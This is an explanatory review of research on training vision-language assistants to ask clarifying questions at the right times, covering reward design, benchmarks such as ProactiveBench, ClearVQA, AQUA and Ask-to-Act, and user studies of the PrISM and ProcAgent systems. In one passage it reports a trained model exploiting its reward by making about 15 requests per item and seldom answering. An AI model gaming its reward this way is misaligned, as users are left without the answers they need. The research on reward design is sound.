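None of the four papers covers the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The most recent model in ProactiveBench is GPT-5.2, and the strongest in AskStream are Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Only InteractiveWorld includes Claude Fable 5.1.

So far, a model's general ability has not reliably predicted how well it asks questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored more than twice as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on AskStream, and some of the smallest models tested on ProactiveBench did better than much larger ones. Newer models may well do better, since they read images more accurately and o4-mini already made good use of hints, but a developer choosing a model for task guidance would still need to test its questions directly.

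## Can models be trained to ask neither too much nor too little?

How often a model asks questions depends largely on what its training rewards. Suppose training gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including a question. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.3 points on average. Guessing therefore never scores worse than asking, however poor the picture is.

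A developer can instead reward the result of the whole conversation, so that asking a question is rewarded when it leads to a correct answer. The reward must also penalize each question, because otherwise training does nothing to discourage the model from asking too many.

### A threshold set by the reward

De Min and colleagues set a reward for asking when they trained two of the models from ProactiveBench to request better pictures. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries replies and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. A correct answer earned 1, a valid request earned *r*, and anything else, including a wrong answer or "I don't know", earned 0.

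If the model's chance of answering correctly is *p*, an answer earns *p* on average. If the model can always make a valid request, a request earns *r*. It should therefore ask when

$$p < r$$

At *r* = 0.5, the model should ask when it is less than 50% sure. If only a share *v* of its requests are valid, the threshold falls to *vr*. At *r* = 1, a model that can always make a valid request should ask whenever it has any doubt, and it gains nothing by answering even when it is certain.

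No single value of *r* suits every decision, because the right value depends on the stakes. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of *M*, a question has a loss of *c*, and the user's reply reveals the right answer. Asking is then better when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*M*, so *r* should equal that number. With the losses used earlier for the coffee water, *r* should be 0.95 before the assistant says "pour" and 0.75 before it says "reheat". For serving chicken, it should be 0.995.

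### What the models learned at each reward

De Min and colleagues trained the models on about 27,000 examples made from unfinished sketches and cropped photographs. The examples included clear pictures as well as unclear ones, so that the models would also learn when to answer. For each example, the model produced eight replies, and the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), favoured those that scored above the average of the eight.

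| Model | Reward for a request | Accuracy | Requests per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Untrained | 11.0% | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.5 | 37.4% | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.75 | 38.6% | 1.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | Untrained | 4.5% | 0.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 1 | 40.7% | 3.7 |

The results for Qwen fit the threshold. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.75 increased requests by a third and accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. At *r* = 1, the model made 15.1 requests per item and seldom answered. On instructional videos, its accuracy fell to 5.4%, compared with 12.4% before training and 55.6% at *r* = 0.75. Each training example ended after one reply, so the model could get its point for a request without ever answering.

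LLaVA did not collapse at *r* = 1, although it made more requests than Qwen at the lower rewards. The threshold describes the behaviour that the reward favours, and one pass through the training data may not have been enough for LLaVA to fully learn that behaviour. LLaVA also usually declined to answer before training.

Training on two scenarios improved results on the other five. The table shows Qwen's accuracy at *r* = 0.75.

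| Scenario | Untrained | Trained | Given the clear picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished sketch (used in training) | 7.9% | 46.2% | 65.5% |
| Cropped photograph (used in training) | 6.3% | 49.4% | 96.0% |
| Instructional video | 12.4% | 55.6% | 84.8% |
| Damaged photograph | 35.9% | 50.1% | 91.5% |
| Obstructed view in a video | 9.5% | 38.1% | 78.6% |
| Object seen from an unhelpful side | 4.9% | 17.4% | 51.7% |
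| Object hidden behind blocks | 0.0% | 13.6% | 100.0% |

Average accuracy on the five new scenarios rose from 12.5% to 35.0%. The remaining gap is widest for hidden objects, where the model made only 0.2 requests per item even though the object isn't visible in the first picture. Finding the object takes several requests in a row, and the model can't practice that when it is trained on single replies. A kitchen assistant trained the same way might ask the user once to look down at the scale, then guess if the display was still out of view.

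These gains mainly show that the models missed fewer questions, because ProactiveBench hardly tests for needless ones.

### ClearVQA: training against both errors

For *ClearVQA*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*) trained models to deal with vague questions from the user rather than poor pictures. They started with clear questions about pictures and had GPT-4 make them vague by removing the words that identified an object, leaving out part of what the user wanted to know, or misspelling a key name. Because they kept the original question, a simulated user could tell whether the model had guessed what the vague version meant. Twelve volunteers checked the test questions.

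Training had two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated example conversations, some with a clarifying question and some with a direct answer. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), discouraged asking both too little and too much by using pairs of replies with one marked as better. When the user's question was vague, the better reply asked for clarification and the worse one answered directly. When the question was clear, the better reply answered correctly and the worse one asked a needless question.

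The researchers then tested the models on an equal mix of vague and clear questions. For the larger model, Ask-LLaVA-13B, 94% of the clarifying questions were about vague requests, but the model asked about only 54% of the vague requests. These figures imply the following error rates:

| Model | Vague requests with no clarifying question | Clear requests with a needless one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructed to ask if unsure | 56% | 19% |
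| Ask-LLaVA-13B | 46% | 4% |

Training nearly eliminated unnecessary questions, but the model still often failed to ask when it should have. On 400 vague questions that people had written for another dataset, it asked for clarification even less often, in 41% of cases.

Asking improved the answers. Ask-LLaVA-13B scored 37.9 out of 100 on vague questions when it could ask and 31.6 when it had to answer directly. To test whether the extra text alone explained the gain, Jian and colleagues replaced the exchange with a description of the picture. The score was then 33.3, so most of the gain came from learning what the user meant.

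The simulated user could reply only "yes" or "no", so the model had to guess a specific meaning, as in "Are you asking which city this is?" Volunteers rated such questions clearer than GPT-4o's, which often just invited the user to give more context. But after a "no", the model rarely made a truly new guess. If it hadn't found the right meaning after three questions, the test discarded the exchange and made the model answer.

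### AQUA: four levels of ambiguity

When a user's question is ambiguous, a model can cover more than one possible answer instead of picking one or asking what the user meant. If there are two mugs on the counter and the user asks what is in "the mug", the assistant can describe both in less time than it takes to ask which one. *AQUA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) built this option into its training data by matching the expected response to the level of ambiguity. The table gives the four levels and shows how often Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose the expected response.

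| Level | Example | Expected response | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "What food is on the baking tray?", with one tray | Answer | 97.1% | 99.6% |
| 1 | "What toppings are on this?", with one hot dog | Infer what "this" means, then answer | 0.1% | 77.0% |
| 2 | "What is this player doing right now?", with two players | Answer for each | 33.3% | 82.2% |
| 3 | "What shape is this furniture?", in a crowded room | Ask which piece | 0.8% | 86.3% |

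To build the dataset, Jang and Kim scored each object in a photograph by its size and position, with size counting for 70%. Photographs with one prominent object went into level 1, those with two or three into level 2, and those with five or more into level 3. Level 0 used random photographs with questions that named the object they asked about. GPT-5 wrote the questions and answers, a smaller model filtered them, and people checked the test set. The dataset has 7,200 items, half of them for training.

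The models first learned to imitate the example responses, then went through a short round of GRPO on 60 examples. A response of the right kind earned a reward of 1, or 0.7 if it contained a factual error, and any other response earned 0. Unnecessary questions and missed questions therefore received the same score. That is a reasonable default for questions about furniture, but not for questions about whether chicken is cooked, where failing to ask could make someone ill.

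Instructions alone were much less effective than training. When Jang and Kim described the possible strategies to GPT-5, it asked for clarification in only 4.8% of the level 3 cases. The largest Qwen2.5-VL model did so in 46.1%. The trained 3B model did better than both while still answering nearly all the clear questions directly.

The low scores at level 1 probably make the problem look worse than it is. The example response at that level first explains what "this" refers to, so a model that only lists the toppings may lose the point even though it has answered the user's question.

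The line between levels 2 and 3 is also partly a matter of taste. For 200 of the items, Jang and Kim asked three people which strategy they would use. The majority agreed with the label for 98 of the 100 items at levels 0 and 1, but for only 64 of the 100 at levels 2 and 3. A model that scores 86% at level 3 has therefore learned to follow the dataset's convention more closely than people do.

To test whether asking a question at level 3 helps, the researchers added one clarifying hint from the user to each of 100 cases. The trained Qwen model then answered 80% correctly, and a trained InternVL3-2B answered 73%. One reply identifying the object the user meant is usually enough, but it can't correct a model's misreading of the picture.

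### Ask-to-Act: a robot that asks too often

The training described so far used still pictures or single replies. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to search a home and ask questions along the way. In their Ask-to-Act task, the user says something like "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" when the home contains several cups. The robot sees only what its camera shows. At each step, it picks one of 116 actions or asks about an object's appearance, location or size, and a simulated user answers "yes" or "no".

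The reward at each step is

$$R_t = w_1 S_t + w_2 G_t + w_3 U_t - w_4 B_t - w_5$$

*S* is 1 if the robot completes the task, *G* is 1 if it reaches an intermediate goal, *U* is 1 if it asks a useful question, and *B* is 1 if it asks more questions than its budget allows. Otherwise, each is 0. The formula's last term is a small penalty for every step. The budget is normally the smallest number of questions that could identify the object. A language model with full knowledge of the home determined in advance which questions would be useful.

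Ramrakhya and colleagues compared this reward with simpler ones and with training the robot to imitate example searches. The "new tasks" were also set in new homes and required more questions than the training tasks did.

| Training | Success, new homes | Questions ÷ minimum | Success, new tasks | Questions ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Reward for intermediate goals | 34.9% | 3.8 | 16.5% | 2.9 |
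| Imitation | 48.2% | 1.5 | 34.1% | 0.8 |
| Full reward | 89.8% | 2.6 | 65.2% | 2.5 |

When rewarded only for success, the robot never asked a question and never succeeded. It probably almost never completed such a long task by chance, so it had nothing to learn from. Directly rewarding useful questions solved that problem.

The robot trained with the full reward was successful, but it asked about five questions where two would have been enough, despite the penalty for exceeding the minimum. The yes-or-no replies may have contributed, because a robot that asks "Is it the red cup?" may then have to ask about the blue and yellow ones. The robot trained by imitation asked fewer questions than it needed on new tasks.

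In another experiment, Ramrakhya and colleagues let the robot ask up to four extra questions without a penalty. It succeeded more often but also asked more questions. A developer could use this to let users choose between fewer questions and fewer mistakes, although each setting in the experiment required training a separate model.

### Charging for every question

A question budget doesn't penalize the robot for asking until it reaches the limit, but some 2026 systems penalize every question. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses a shopping task in which a customer asks a question such as "What size is that jacket?" and might mean any of several jackets. The model gains 1 point for identifying the right item, loses 1 for the wrong item and loses 0.1 for each question it asks, with a limit of three questions.

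A guess that is right with probability *p* earns an average reward of 2*p* − 1, so guessing between two equally likely jackets earns 0 on average. A question that settles the matter and leads to the right answer earns 0.9. The model should therefore ask such a question whenever it is less than 95% sure of its guess.

The untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the cases that needed one. Most of its questions were offers of further help, such as adding the item to the cart. It scored an average of 0.486 per case, below the 0.584 it scored when told to answer immediately.

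The researchers then compared several training methods. In one, the model imitated a program that knew the right item and always asked the most useful question. GRPO rewarded whole conversations, and ArCHer also estimated the value of each turn. In their own method, BACE, a fixed model wrote both a question and an answer, and a small trained component chose between them by tracking which items were still possible.

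| Training | Asked the right number when two were needed | When three or more were needed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 89.1% | 66.7% | 0.938 |
| GRPO | 70.2% | 35.0% | 0.926 |
| ArCHer | 64.7% | 34.2% | 0.918 |
| BACE | 85.3% | 83.3% | 0.940 |

GRPO gives every turn of a conversation the same credit, so it can't distinguish a useful question from a redundant one in the same conversation. In one of its five runs, the model mostly stopped asking second questions. BACE did better at deciding when to stop asking, but it barely beat imitation overall, and only 48 test cases needed three or more questions.

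All four methods almost eliminated needless and missed first questions, but the task made that easy because the model received a text list of the possible items, and the list had only one item when the request was clear. Khebour and Krishnaswamy found that imitating just 150 examples was nearly enough for the model to learn when to ask the first question. A kitchen assistant has no such list and must work out the possibilities from the video.

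A price can also be built into the score that researchers use to compare systems. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, studied a simulated household robot that helps the same people over several days, and scored it by

$$U = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \text{questions per step}}$$

A version prompted with examples was highly accurate but asked the most questions. The version trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for asking balanced accuracy and questions better. The researchers acknowledge that their score penalizes every question equally. The penalty is also large: a robot that is right 60% of the time without asking scores 0.60, while one that asks once at every step can't score above 0.50, even if it is always right. That penalty might suit a robot that fetches cushions, but it would be far too high for one that checks whether chicken is cooked.

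### Paying for the answer instead of the question

ProactiveBench rewards any valid request, whether or not it helps. Other recent methods tie the reward more closely to the result. *Reasoning While Asking* (January 2026), a method for language models, counts the quality of the questions toward the reward only if the final answer is right. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises a fixed model's support for the correct answer.

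Like information gain, this second measure can reward a question that makes no difference to the advice. A penalty for each question would cancel small rewards of this kind.

*Clarify or Answer* (2026) deals with questions that a picture alone can't settle. It gives a clarifying question 0.5 points if it ends in a question mark and has fewer than 50 words, and deducts 0.5 otherwise. It also rewards the question for targeting the missing context and for resembling one written by a person. These rewards can teach a model to phrase a question well, but they don't measure whether the user's reply improved the answer.

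### From simulated users to a kitchen

The simulated users in these experiments generally know the answer and give it correctly. Since wrong answers make questions less valuable, as in the coffee example, a model trained with such users would ask too often in a real kitchen. Developers can reduce this problem by having the simulated user sometimes misremember or reply "I don't know".

Simulated users also don't get tired of questions unless a developer designs them to. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes training a model with simulated users whose patience varies, so the model has to ask its most useful questions first. In the accompanying study with people, however, the assistant asked a question at every turn, up to 15, unless the participant stopped it, which a cook with wet hands shouldn't have to do.

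The models trained on ProactiveBench, ClearVQA, AQUA and Ask-to-Act are also small, with between 0.5 and 13 billion parameters, and a larger model may need less training or respond differently to the same reward. Most of the tests require a reply to every picture, whereas an assistant that watches a task should usually stay silent. None of the rewards gives a larger penalty for a question asked in the middle of a pour than for one asked between steps.

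A developer could address several of these gaps with recordings of people making coffee, provided that a thermometer out of the assistant's view logs the true water temperature. The training could then use three versions of the same moment:

- The kettle has a readable display that shows 200 °F, so the assistant should say nothing.
- The kettle is plain, but the assistant saw it boil a minute ago, so it should also say nothing.
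- The kettle is plain and the assistant didn't see it boil, so it should ask before the user starts to pour.

The reward could use the losses from the coffee example, with a larger penalty for a question asked at a bad moment. An assistant that always asked would lose points on the first two versions, and one that never asked would lose points on the third whenever the water had gone cold.

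## What happens when people use assistants that ask?

Most of the evidence so far comes from recordings, benchmarks and simulated users. In the most informative study of real people using an assistant that asks questions, the assistant was PrISM, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed for tasks such as making a latte or dressing a wound. PrISM follows the user through a smartwatch's microphone and motion sensors instead of a camera. This suits people who don't want a camera at home, but it provides much weaker evidence than video. PrISM therefore asks which step the user is on, not about facts such as the temperature of the water.

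### Tracking a task from the wrist

*PrISM-Tracker* (Arakawa, Yakura and colleagues, 2022) introduced the tracking method. A recognition model estimates the user's current step from each short stretch of sound and movement. Many steps, such as fetching a towel, are brief and quiet, so these estimates are often wrong. The tracker corrects them with a transition graph, which holds the probability that each step follows another and the time each step usually takes. If the sound suggests the user is washing the filter before they have brewed any coffee, the graph gives that estimate a low probability.

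When 15 people made a latte in 19 steps, the tracker identified the current step 71.0% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the recognition model alone. When 23 skin-cancer patients dressed a wound in 12 steps, the tracker was right 56.7% of the time and the recognition model alone 37.3%.

The researchers then simulated a user who correctly answered two questions when the tracker was unsure. Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points for lattes and by 15.6 for wound care, where the tracking was poorer. Real answers would help less, because the assistant can misunderstand them. When the researchers used a language model to identify steps from the patients' spoken narration, it was right 85.1% of the time.

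*Scaling Context-Aware Task Assistants that Learn from Demonstration* (Arakawa, Patidar and colleagues, 2025) turned the tracker into an assistant that talks with the user through earbuds. The assistant starts replying about two seconds after the user stops speaking, and it says "I don't know" to questions it would need a camera to answer.

The new tracker first checks whether anything informative is happening. At an active moment, it combines the recognition model's output with the transition graph. At an idle one, it assumes that the user is still on the same step:

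$$p_{t+1}(i, \tau) = p_t(i, \tau - 1)$$

Here $p_t(i, \tau)$ is the probability that, at time *t*, the user is on step *i* and has been on it for τ frames.

The 2022 tracker needed many recorded sessions to learn the graph. The 2025 version needs only one demonstration, because a language model writes 20 plausible orders for the steps and the demonstration supplies their durations. When it was trained on one latte session, its F1 score, averaged over the steps, was 49.7%, compared with 13.1% for the older tracker. On wound care it scored only 14.0%, so in that task it would depend almost entirely on what the patient said.

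### When PrISM asks

PrISM regularly computes the entropy of its probabilities for the user's progress. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, it asks, "Can you tell me what you are doing?" It can ask this at most twice per session. Arakawa and colleagues chose a threshold that the entropy exceeded about twice per session in their training recordings.

This rule is easy to build, but it doesn't account for how useful the answer would be, so PrISM could use both questions on cleaning steps that the user can do in any order. The cap at least limits how much such questions can annoy the user.

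Reminders don't count toward the cap. For the latte task, the researchers chose two steps that people often forget or that matter for safety: cleaning the steam wand and dumping the coffee grounds. PrISM gives a reminder when it estimates that the user is approaching one of these steps.

It also words its answers so that users can notice when it is wrong about which step they are on. If someone asks "What's next?", it may reply, "If you have attached the filter, adjust the grind level." A user who hasn't attached the filter can then correct it.

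### What an answer changes

PrISM's belief state assigns probabilities to possible histories of the session, not just to possible current steps. A language model checks the conversation for any current, past or future step the user has revealed. PrISM then sets the probability of every history that contradicts this information to zero.

Suppose the user has steamed the milk and four histories are possible. The last two columns show the probabilities after each answer, rescaled to add up to 100%.

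| History | Before | "I haven't cleaned the wand" | "I'm pouring the milk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wand clean, now pouring milk | 40% | 0% | 61.5% |
| Wand dirty, now pouring milk | 25% | 62.5% | 38.5% |
| Wand clean, now washing the jug | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Wand dirty, now washing the jug | 15% | 37.5% | 0% |

From the first answer, the assistant can determine that it should remind the user to clean the wand, but not which step the user is on. The second answer identifies the step but not whether the wand is clean. If the assistant only needs to decide whether to give the reminder, it should therefore ask about the wand rather than what the user is doing.

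Users also give PrISM information without being asked. They may describe what they are doing, or ask what comes after a step they have just finished. If an instruction starts with "If you have wiped the wand" and the user replies "OK", the reply can count as confirmation that they have wiped it. This is risky because people also say "OK" without listening closely.

Setting a history's probability to zero makes no allowance for the assistant having misunderstood the user. In the latte study described below, the language model interpreted 92% of exchanges correctly. Later exchanges usually corrected the mistakes, but a user who says little gives PrISM few chances to recover. A more cautious assistant could lower the probability of histories that contradict the user's answer without setting it to zero. If it allowed for an 8% chance of having misunderstood "I haven't cleaned the wand", it would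 still give the wand an 11.5% chance of being clean, and later evidence could raise that figure again.

### The latte study

Arakawa and colleagues tested the assistant with 20 people who had never used the espresso machine and were unfamiliar with making lattes. Everyone saw a list of the steps and a video before starting. One group used the full assistant, and the other used a version that answered questions but never spoke first and didn't update its beliefs from the conversation.

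| Measure | Answers only | Two-way dialogue | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking accuracy (F1) | 45.4% | 71.3% | Yes |
| Inappropriate responses | 27.1% | 9.4% | Yes |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 68.5 | 83.3 | Yes |
| Time to finish | 634 seconds | 482 seconds | No |
| User utterances per session | 19.6 | 12.7 | No |

Better tracking explains most of the drop in inappropriate responses. Many of the bad ones were replies to vague questions such as "What is the next step?", which an assistant can answer only if it knows the current step. In one session, the full assistant lost track of the user during cleaning and asked what they were doing. The user said they had just wiped the wand, and the tracker recovered.

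The full assistant intervened an average of 3.9 times per session, about the total for two reminders and two questions, but Arakawa and colleagues do not report how many of these interventions were questions. Users of the full assistant nevertheless reported a lower overall workload on a standard questionnaire and were more likely to say that its help was worth the effort.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how reliable they rated the answers. The researchers suspect that people with the simpler version rephrased their questions until they got a useful answer. One of these participants learned to say "I have done brewing coffee, what's next?" instead of asking only for the next step.

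The study was too small to show whether the full assistant saves time. The difference in completion time looks large, but individual times varied widely, and the comparison included only the 17 people who finished the task properly.

The study also can't show how much the questions helped. The researchers added questions, reminders and belief updates together, and they told only the users of the full assistant that describing their actions would help it. When a user told the simpler version "I have done brewing coffee", it didn't use the remark to update its tracker. An assistant that used such remarks but never asked anything might have produced much of the same improvement. To find out, researchers would need a third group whose assistant updates its beliefs from the conversation but doesn't ask questions or give reminders.

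### Using the assistant repeatedly

In a further study, six new participants each made four lattes within a week. All asked fewer questions as they learned the task. Four also stopped describing their actions, and tracking accuracy for them had fallen to about 62% by the last session. It stayed at about 75% for the other two, who enjoyed talking to the assistant and kept doing so.

As users gain experience, they give the assistant less information and also need less help. This is a reason for the assistant to ask fewer questions, even though it has less information. Human guides also hold back with people who can work alone. In the WTaG kitchen recordings, they said nothing after about 70% of completed steps.

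Participants said one or two questions per session were acceptable even once they knew the task, and one found that a question brought their attention back to the task. Their preferences for reminders varied more: three wanted reminders in advance throughout the study, while the other three gradually switched to hearing only about steps they had forgotten. With only six participants, these results are stronger evidence that users need a choice of settings than that two questions is the right limit.

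### When the camera and the task order disagree

*ProcAgent* uses a fixed camera to guide people through furniture assembly. It asks the user when what it sees conflicts with the order in which the steps should happen. All of its models run on a small computer in the room, so no video has to leave the home. The system works in three stages:

1. A fast model compares each video frame with descriptions of the steps and proposes what the user is doing, such as flipping the table over. It takes a majority vote over recent frames, so that a hand passing in front of the camera has less effect.
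2. If the proposal would change the recorded state of the task, a stronger VLM examines three frames and answers whether the action is really happening. If it answers no, the system drops the proposal without bothering the user.
3. A task model checks whether the action is allowed yet. For example, the user can attach the four legs in any order, but must attach all of them before flipping the table.

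If the action passes both checks, the system records it silently. But suppose the stronger model confirms that the user is flipping the table, and the system has counted only one attached leg. The user may have made a mistake, the model may have misread the action, or the system may have miscounted the legs. ProcAgent can't determine which, so it asks the user.

If the user agrees that something is wrong, ProcAgent explains the missing step. If the user disagrees, it drops the objection, because its designers treat the user as the "final authority". The designers argue that when people use an assistant by choice, a needless intervention is worse than a missed one. But after a disagreement the system keeps its earlier record, so an error such as a miscounted leg can remain until the user corrects it in a separate dialogue.

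The researchers tested versions of the system on 15 recordings of people assembling IKEA furniture. The table shows how often each version identified the current step and how often it correctly judged whether an action was in order.

| Version | Current step | Order of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 87.9% | 42.9% |
| With the stronger model | 82.6% | 47.1% |
| With the stronger model and task order | 86.0% | 39.4% |
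| Everything except user confirmation | 85.5% | 39.4% |
| Everything, including user confirmation | 83.7% | 72.8% |

Adding the task order without user confirmation made judgements of order slightly worse, because the system rejected some correct actions when the picture was ambiguous. Adding user confirmation then raised the score by 33 points, by far the largest improvement in the test.

That figure is a best case, because the confirming user was a simple program that responded only when the system had made an error about the order, so the test included no needless questions. The people in the recordings also made no ordering mistakes, so every conflict came from a system error. The result shows that correct answers can repair the system's record, but it does not show that ProcAgent catches users' mistakes or interrupts them at an acceptable rate.

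The researchers chose a version that checks with the user if it has detected no change for 20 seconds. This could increase the number of interruptions, because someone carefully lining up a table leg could easily take that long.

In a separate study, ten people each assembled a coffee table with ProcAgent and without a manual. All rated its feedback as clear and useful for deciding what to do next. Most didn't find it mentally demanding, but they were less sure whether to trust its unprompted interventions. Nobody used another assistant or a paper manual for comparison, so the survey can't show that ProcAgent's questions made assembly easier or more accurate.

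### Can the assistant trust the answer?

Someone who has made a mistake often doesn't realise it, so asking them may only confirm the error. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds this possibility into a set of simulated tasks, in which an AI assistant guides a simulated person through cooking, household chores or changing phone settings. A VLM plays the person, with a particular level of skill, trust in AI, speed and tolerance for interruptions.

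At chosen moments, the software takes over the simulated person's actions and makes them do something wrong, such as putting raw fish on a plate. If the person is supposed to believe the action is correct, the model playing them must treat it as its own choice and not hint that anything is wrong. An assistant that asked this person "Is everything all right with the fish?" could be told yes even though the fish is raw. A trusting person changes course after the first correct warning, while a sceptical one also wants to see the evidence.

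The benchmark's judges compare the assistant's claims with the simulator's record of what happened, even if the simulated person agreed with those claims. A kitchen assistant has no such record, so it has to rely on its own observations and estimate how likely the user is to be right.

Some answers are wrong only because they come too early. One simulated person says "I already grabbed them both" about two seconds before it has finished picking up the second object. Another claims to have the milk while still reaching for it. If the assistant immediately ruled out every history that contradicted the answer, as PrISM does, it could lose track of a step the person was still performing. A real cook might say "done" while reaching for the salt, so the assistant should check the next few frames before it records the step as complete.

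The assistant can also be the one who makes the mistake. In one cooking session, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra said that both potatoes were already on the plate and told the person to throw away a third one. The person replied that there was only one. The assistant admitted that it might have miscounted, and the person then cooked another potato and completed the order. An assistant that always relied on its own count would have made the mistake worse.

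The recorded sessions suggest that such failures are common even with strong models. With Claude Opus 5.5, which had the best average success rate, the simulated person completed 53.5% of tasks in time. That result assumes a short, fixed response delay. When Zheng and colleagues used the model's real response times, which averaged 6.4 seconds in the cooking tasks, success in those tasks fell from 57.1% to 31.8%. The share of errors the model prevented fell from 67.0% to 43.6%, because many warnings came too late. Preventing an error by asking a question takes even longer, since the person must reply before the assistant can give the right advice.

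### When the user doesn't answer

Zheng and colleagues also had 45 people play the cooking game with AI assistants. The players replied to 2.0% of the assistants' remarks within ten ticks of the game's clock (about 12 seconds at the simulator's usual speed), compared with 79.0% for the simulated users.

The 98% figure covers all remarks, not just questions, and the players had to type their replies on the keyboard they used to control the game. It therefore doesn't mean that real cooks would ignore 98% of spoken questions. PrISM's users could answer aloud without putting anything down. But the gap shows that a designer can't use a talkative simulated user to estimate how often people will reply.

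The researchers also used the same simulator to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. Its success rate on cooking scenarios kept out of training rose from 33.3% to 42.2%. That is a useful gain, but a model trained with simulated users who nearly always reply may not learn what to do when a person stays silent.

If the assistant asks whether the filter is in place and the user keeps grinding beans without answering, the assistant should not treat the silence as a yes, because it is about as uncertain as before. It can look at the filter again when the user moves, or give the advice it would have given without asking. It should repeat the question only if the answer is important enough to justify a second interruption.

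A user's lack of objection is also weak evidence that the assistant is right. In the human study, people the researchers classed as having low trust in AI disputed the assistant's claims in 30.1% of their utterances, compared with 8.7% for those with high trust. The assistants may have made different mistakes with the two groups, but some people are probably more willing to correct an assistant than others. A trusting user who says "yes" may partly be repeating what the assistant just suggested.

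### Who has the last word on whether chicken is cooked?

ProcAgent's rule of deferring to the user is reasonable for assembling a coffee table, because a user who wrongly insists that all four legs are attached will soon notice the missing ones and can turn the table back over. The rule is riskier for cooking, because a cook who wrongly insists that chicken is done may not find out until someone is ill.

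People do make this kind of mistake, at least in a game. Zheng and colleagues analysed 55 sessions in which people cooked without an assistant, and players served raw food in seven of them. These were honest mistakes, in which players misjudged the food or lost track of it. Real cooks may do better, because the game's controls and rules were new to the players.

The danger of treating the user as the final authority is that the assistant discards its other evidence. Suppose it saw the chicken go into the pan only a few minutes ago and thinks there is an 80% chance that it is undercooked. The cook says that it looks done. If the cook's judgement is wrong one time in five, there is still a 50% chance that the chicken is undercooked:

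$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.5$$

An assistant that accepted the answer without question would treat this chance as zero and tell the cook to serve the chicken. But a judgement by eye may be too weak as evidence to change the right advice, as the earlier calculation with unreliable answers showed.

As in the earlier chicken examples, the assistant should ask for a thermometer reading instead. The user then doesn't have to know what temperature is safe, and the assistant can compare the number with what it has seen. If the thermometer shows 170 °F after the chicken has been in the pan for three minutes, the tip may be touching the pan, and the assistant can ask for a second reading from another spot.

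A temperature the cook reports can still be wrong, because they may read an old number, confuse Celsius with Fahrenheit or say what they expect to see. A connected thermometer, or a digital display in view of the camera, is safer. If no thermometer is available, the assistant should recommend cooking the chicken longer and explain that it can't confirm the meat is safe. The cook still decides what to do with the chicken, but the assistant shouldn't present the cook's guess as fact.

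Neither PrISM nor ProcAgent tested this approach with users. PrISM's questions were about the current step and ProcAgent's were about the order of assembly, so it is still unclear how often people would fetch a thermometer when asked, or how accurately they would report the reading.

### Cooks who can't see the answer

Some users can't answer a visual question. *AROMA* (Ning, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking assistant for blind and low-vision people who want to follow video recipes. A wearable camera shows the assistant the kitchen, and the cook tells it what they can feel, smell, taste or hear. The assistant compares both with the video.

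For example, a cook might say the dough feels sticky while the camera shows it is thinner than the dough in the recipe. Neither observation alone fully describes the dough. In another example from Ning and colleagues, a blind cook chops a few pieces of onion, judges their thickness by touch and holds one up to the camera to ask whether it is right. The assistant replies that the recipe uses thicker pieces.

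AROMA mainly answers the cook's questions and gives warnings, such as when the cook seems to have forgotten to salt the pasta water. But the same division of work can guide an assistant's own questions. The assistant should ask about things the cook can perceive and use the camera for visual information.

| What the assistant needs to know | Question that relies on sight | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
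| Whether water is boiling | "Do you see large bubbles?" | "Can you hear it bubbling hard?" |
| Whether dough is too wet | "Does it look sticky?" | "Does it stick to your fingers?" |
| Whether garlic is burning | "Has it turned dark brown?" | "Does it smell bitter?" |
| Whether chicken is at 165 °F | "What does the display show?" | "Can you use a talking thermometer?" |

A talking thermometer is especially useful because both the cook and the assistant can hear the temperature. The assistant should never ask anyone to taste chicken to check whether it is cooked, or to touch a pan to check whether the heat is on.

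Ning and colleagues tested AROMA with eight blind or low-vision people, who each cooked one of three dishes in their own kitchen or another place they chose. The researchers point out that people with sensory impairments may be unable to notice some errors without help. If an assistant misreads a label and tells the user to add salt instead of sugar, a sighted cook may see the mistake before adding it, but a blind cook may find out only on tasting the food. The assistant therefore has more reason to ask a blind cook beforehand, rather than guess and rely on a later correction.

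Questions about touch, smell and sound can help sighted cooks too, since a camera can't feel dough or smell burning garlic. Requests to move the camera need more care. A blind cook can't check whether the scale is in view, so "Show me the display" gives them little guidance. "Turn the scale so that the buttons face you, then tilt your head down" refers to things they can feel, and the assistant can tell them when to stop.
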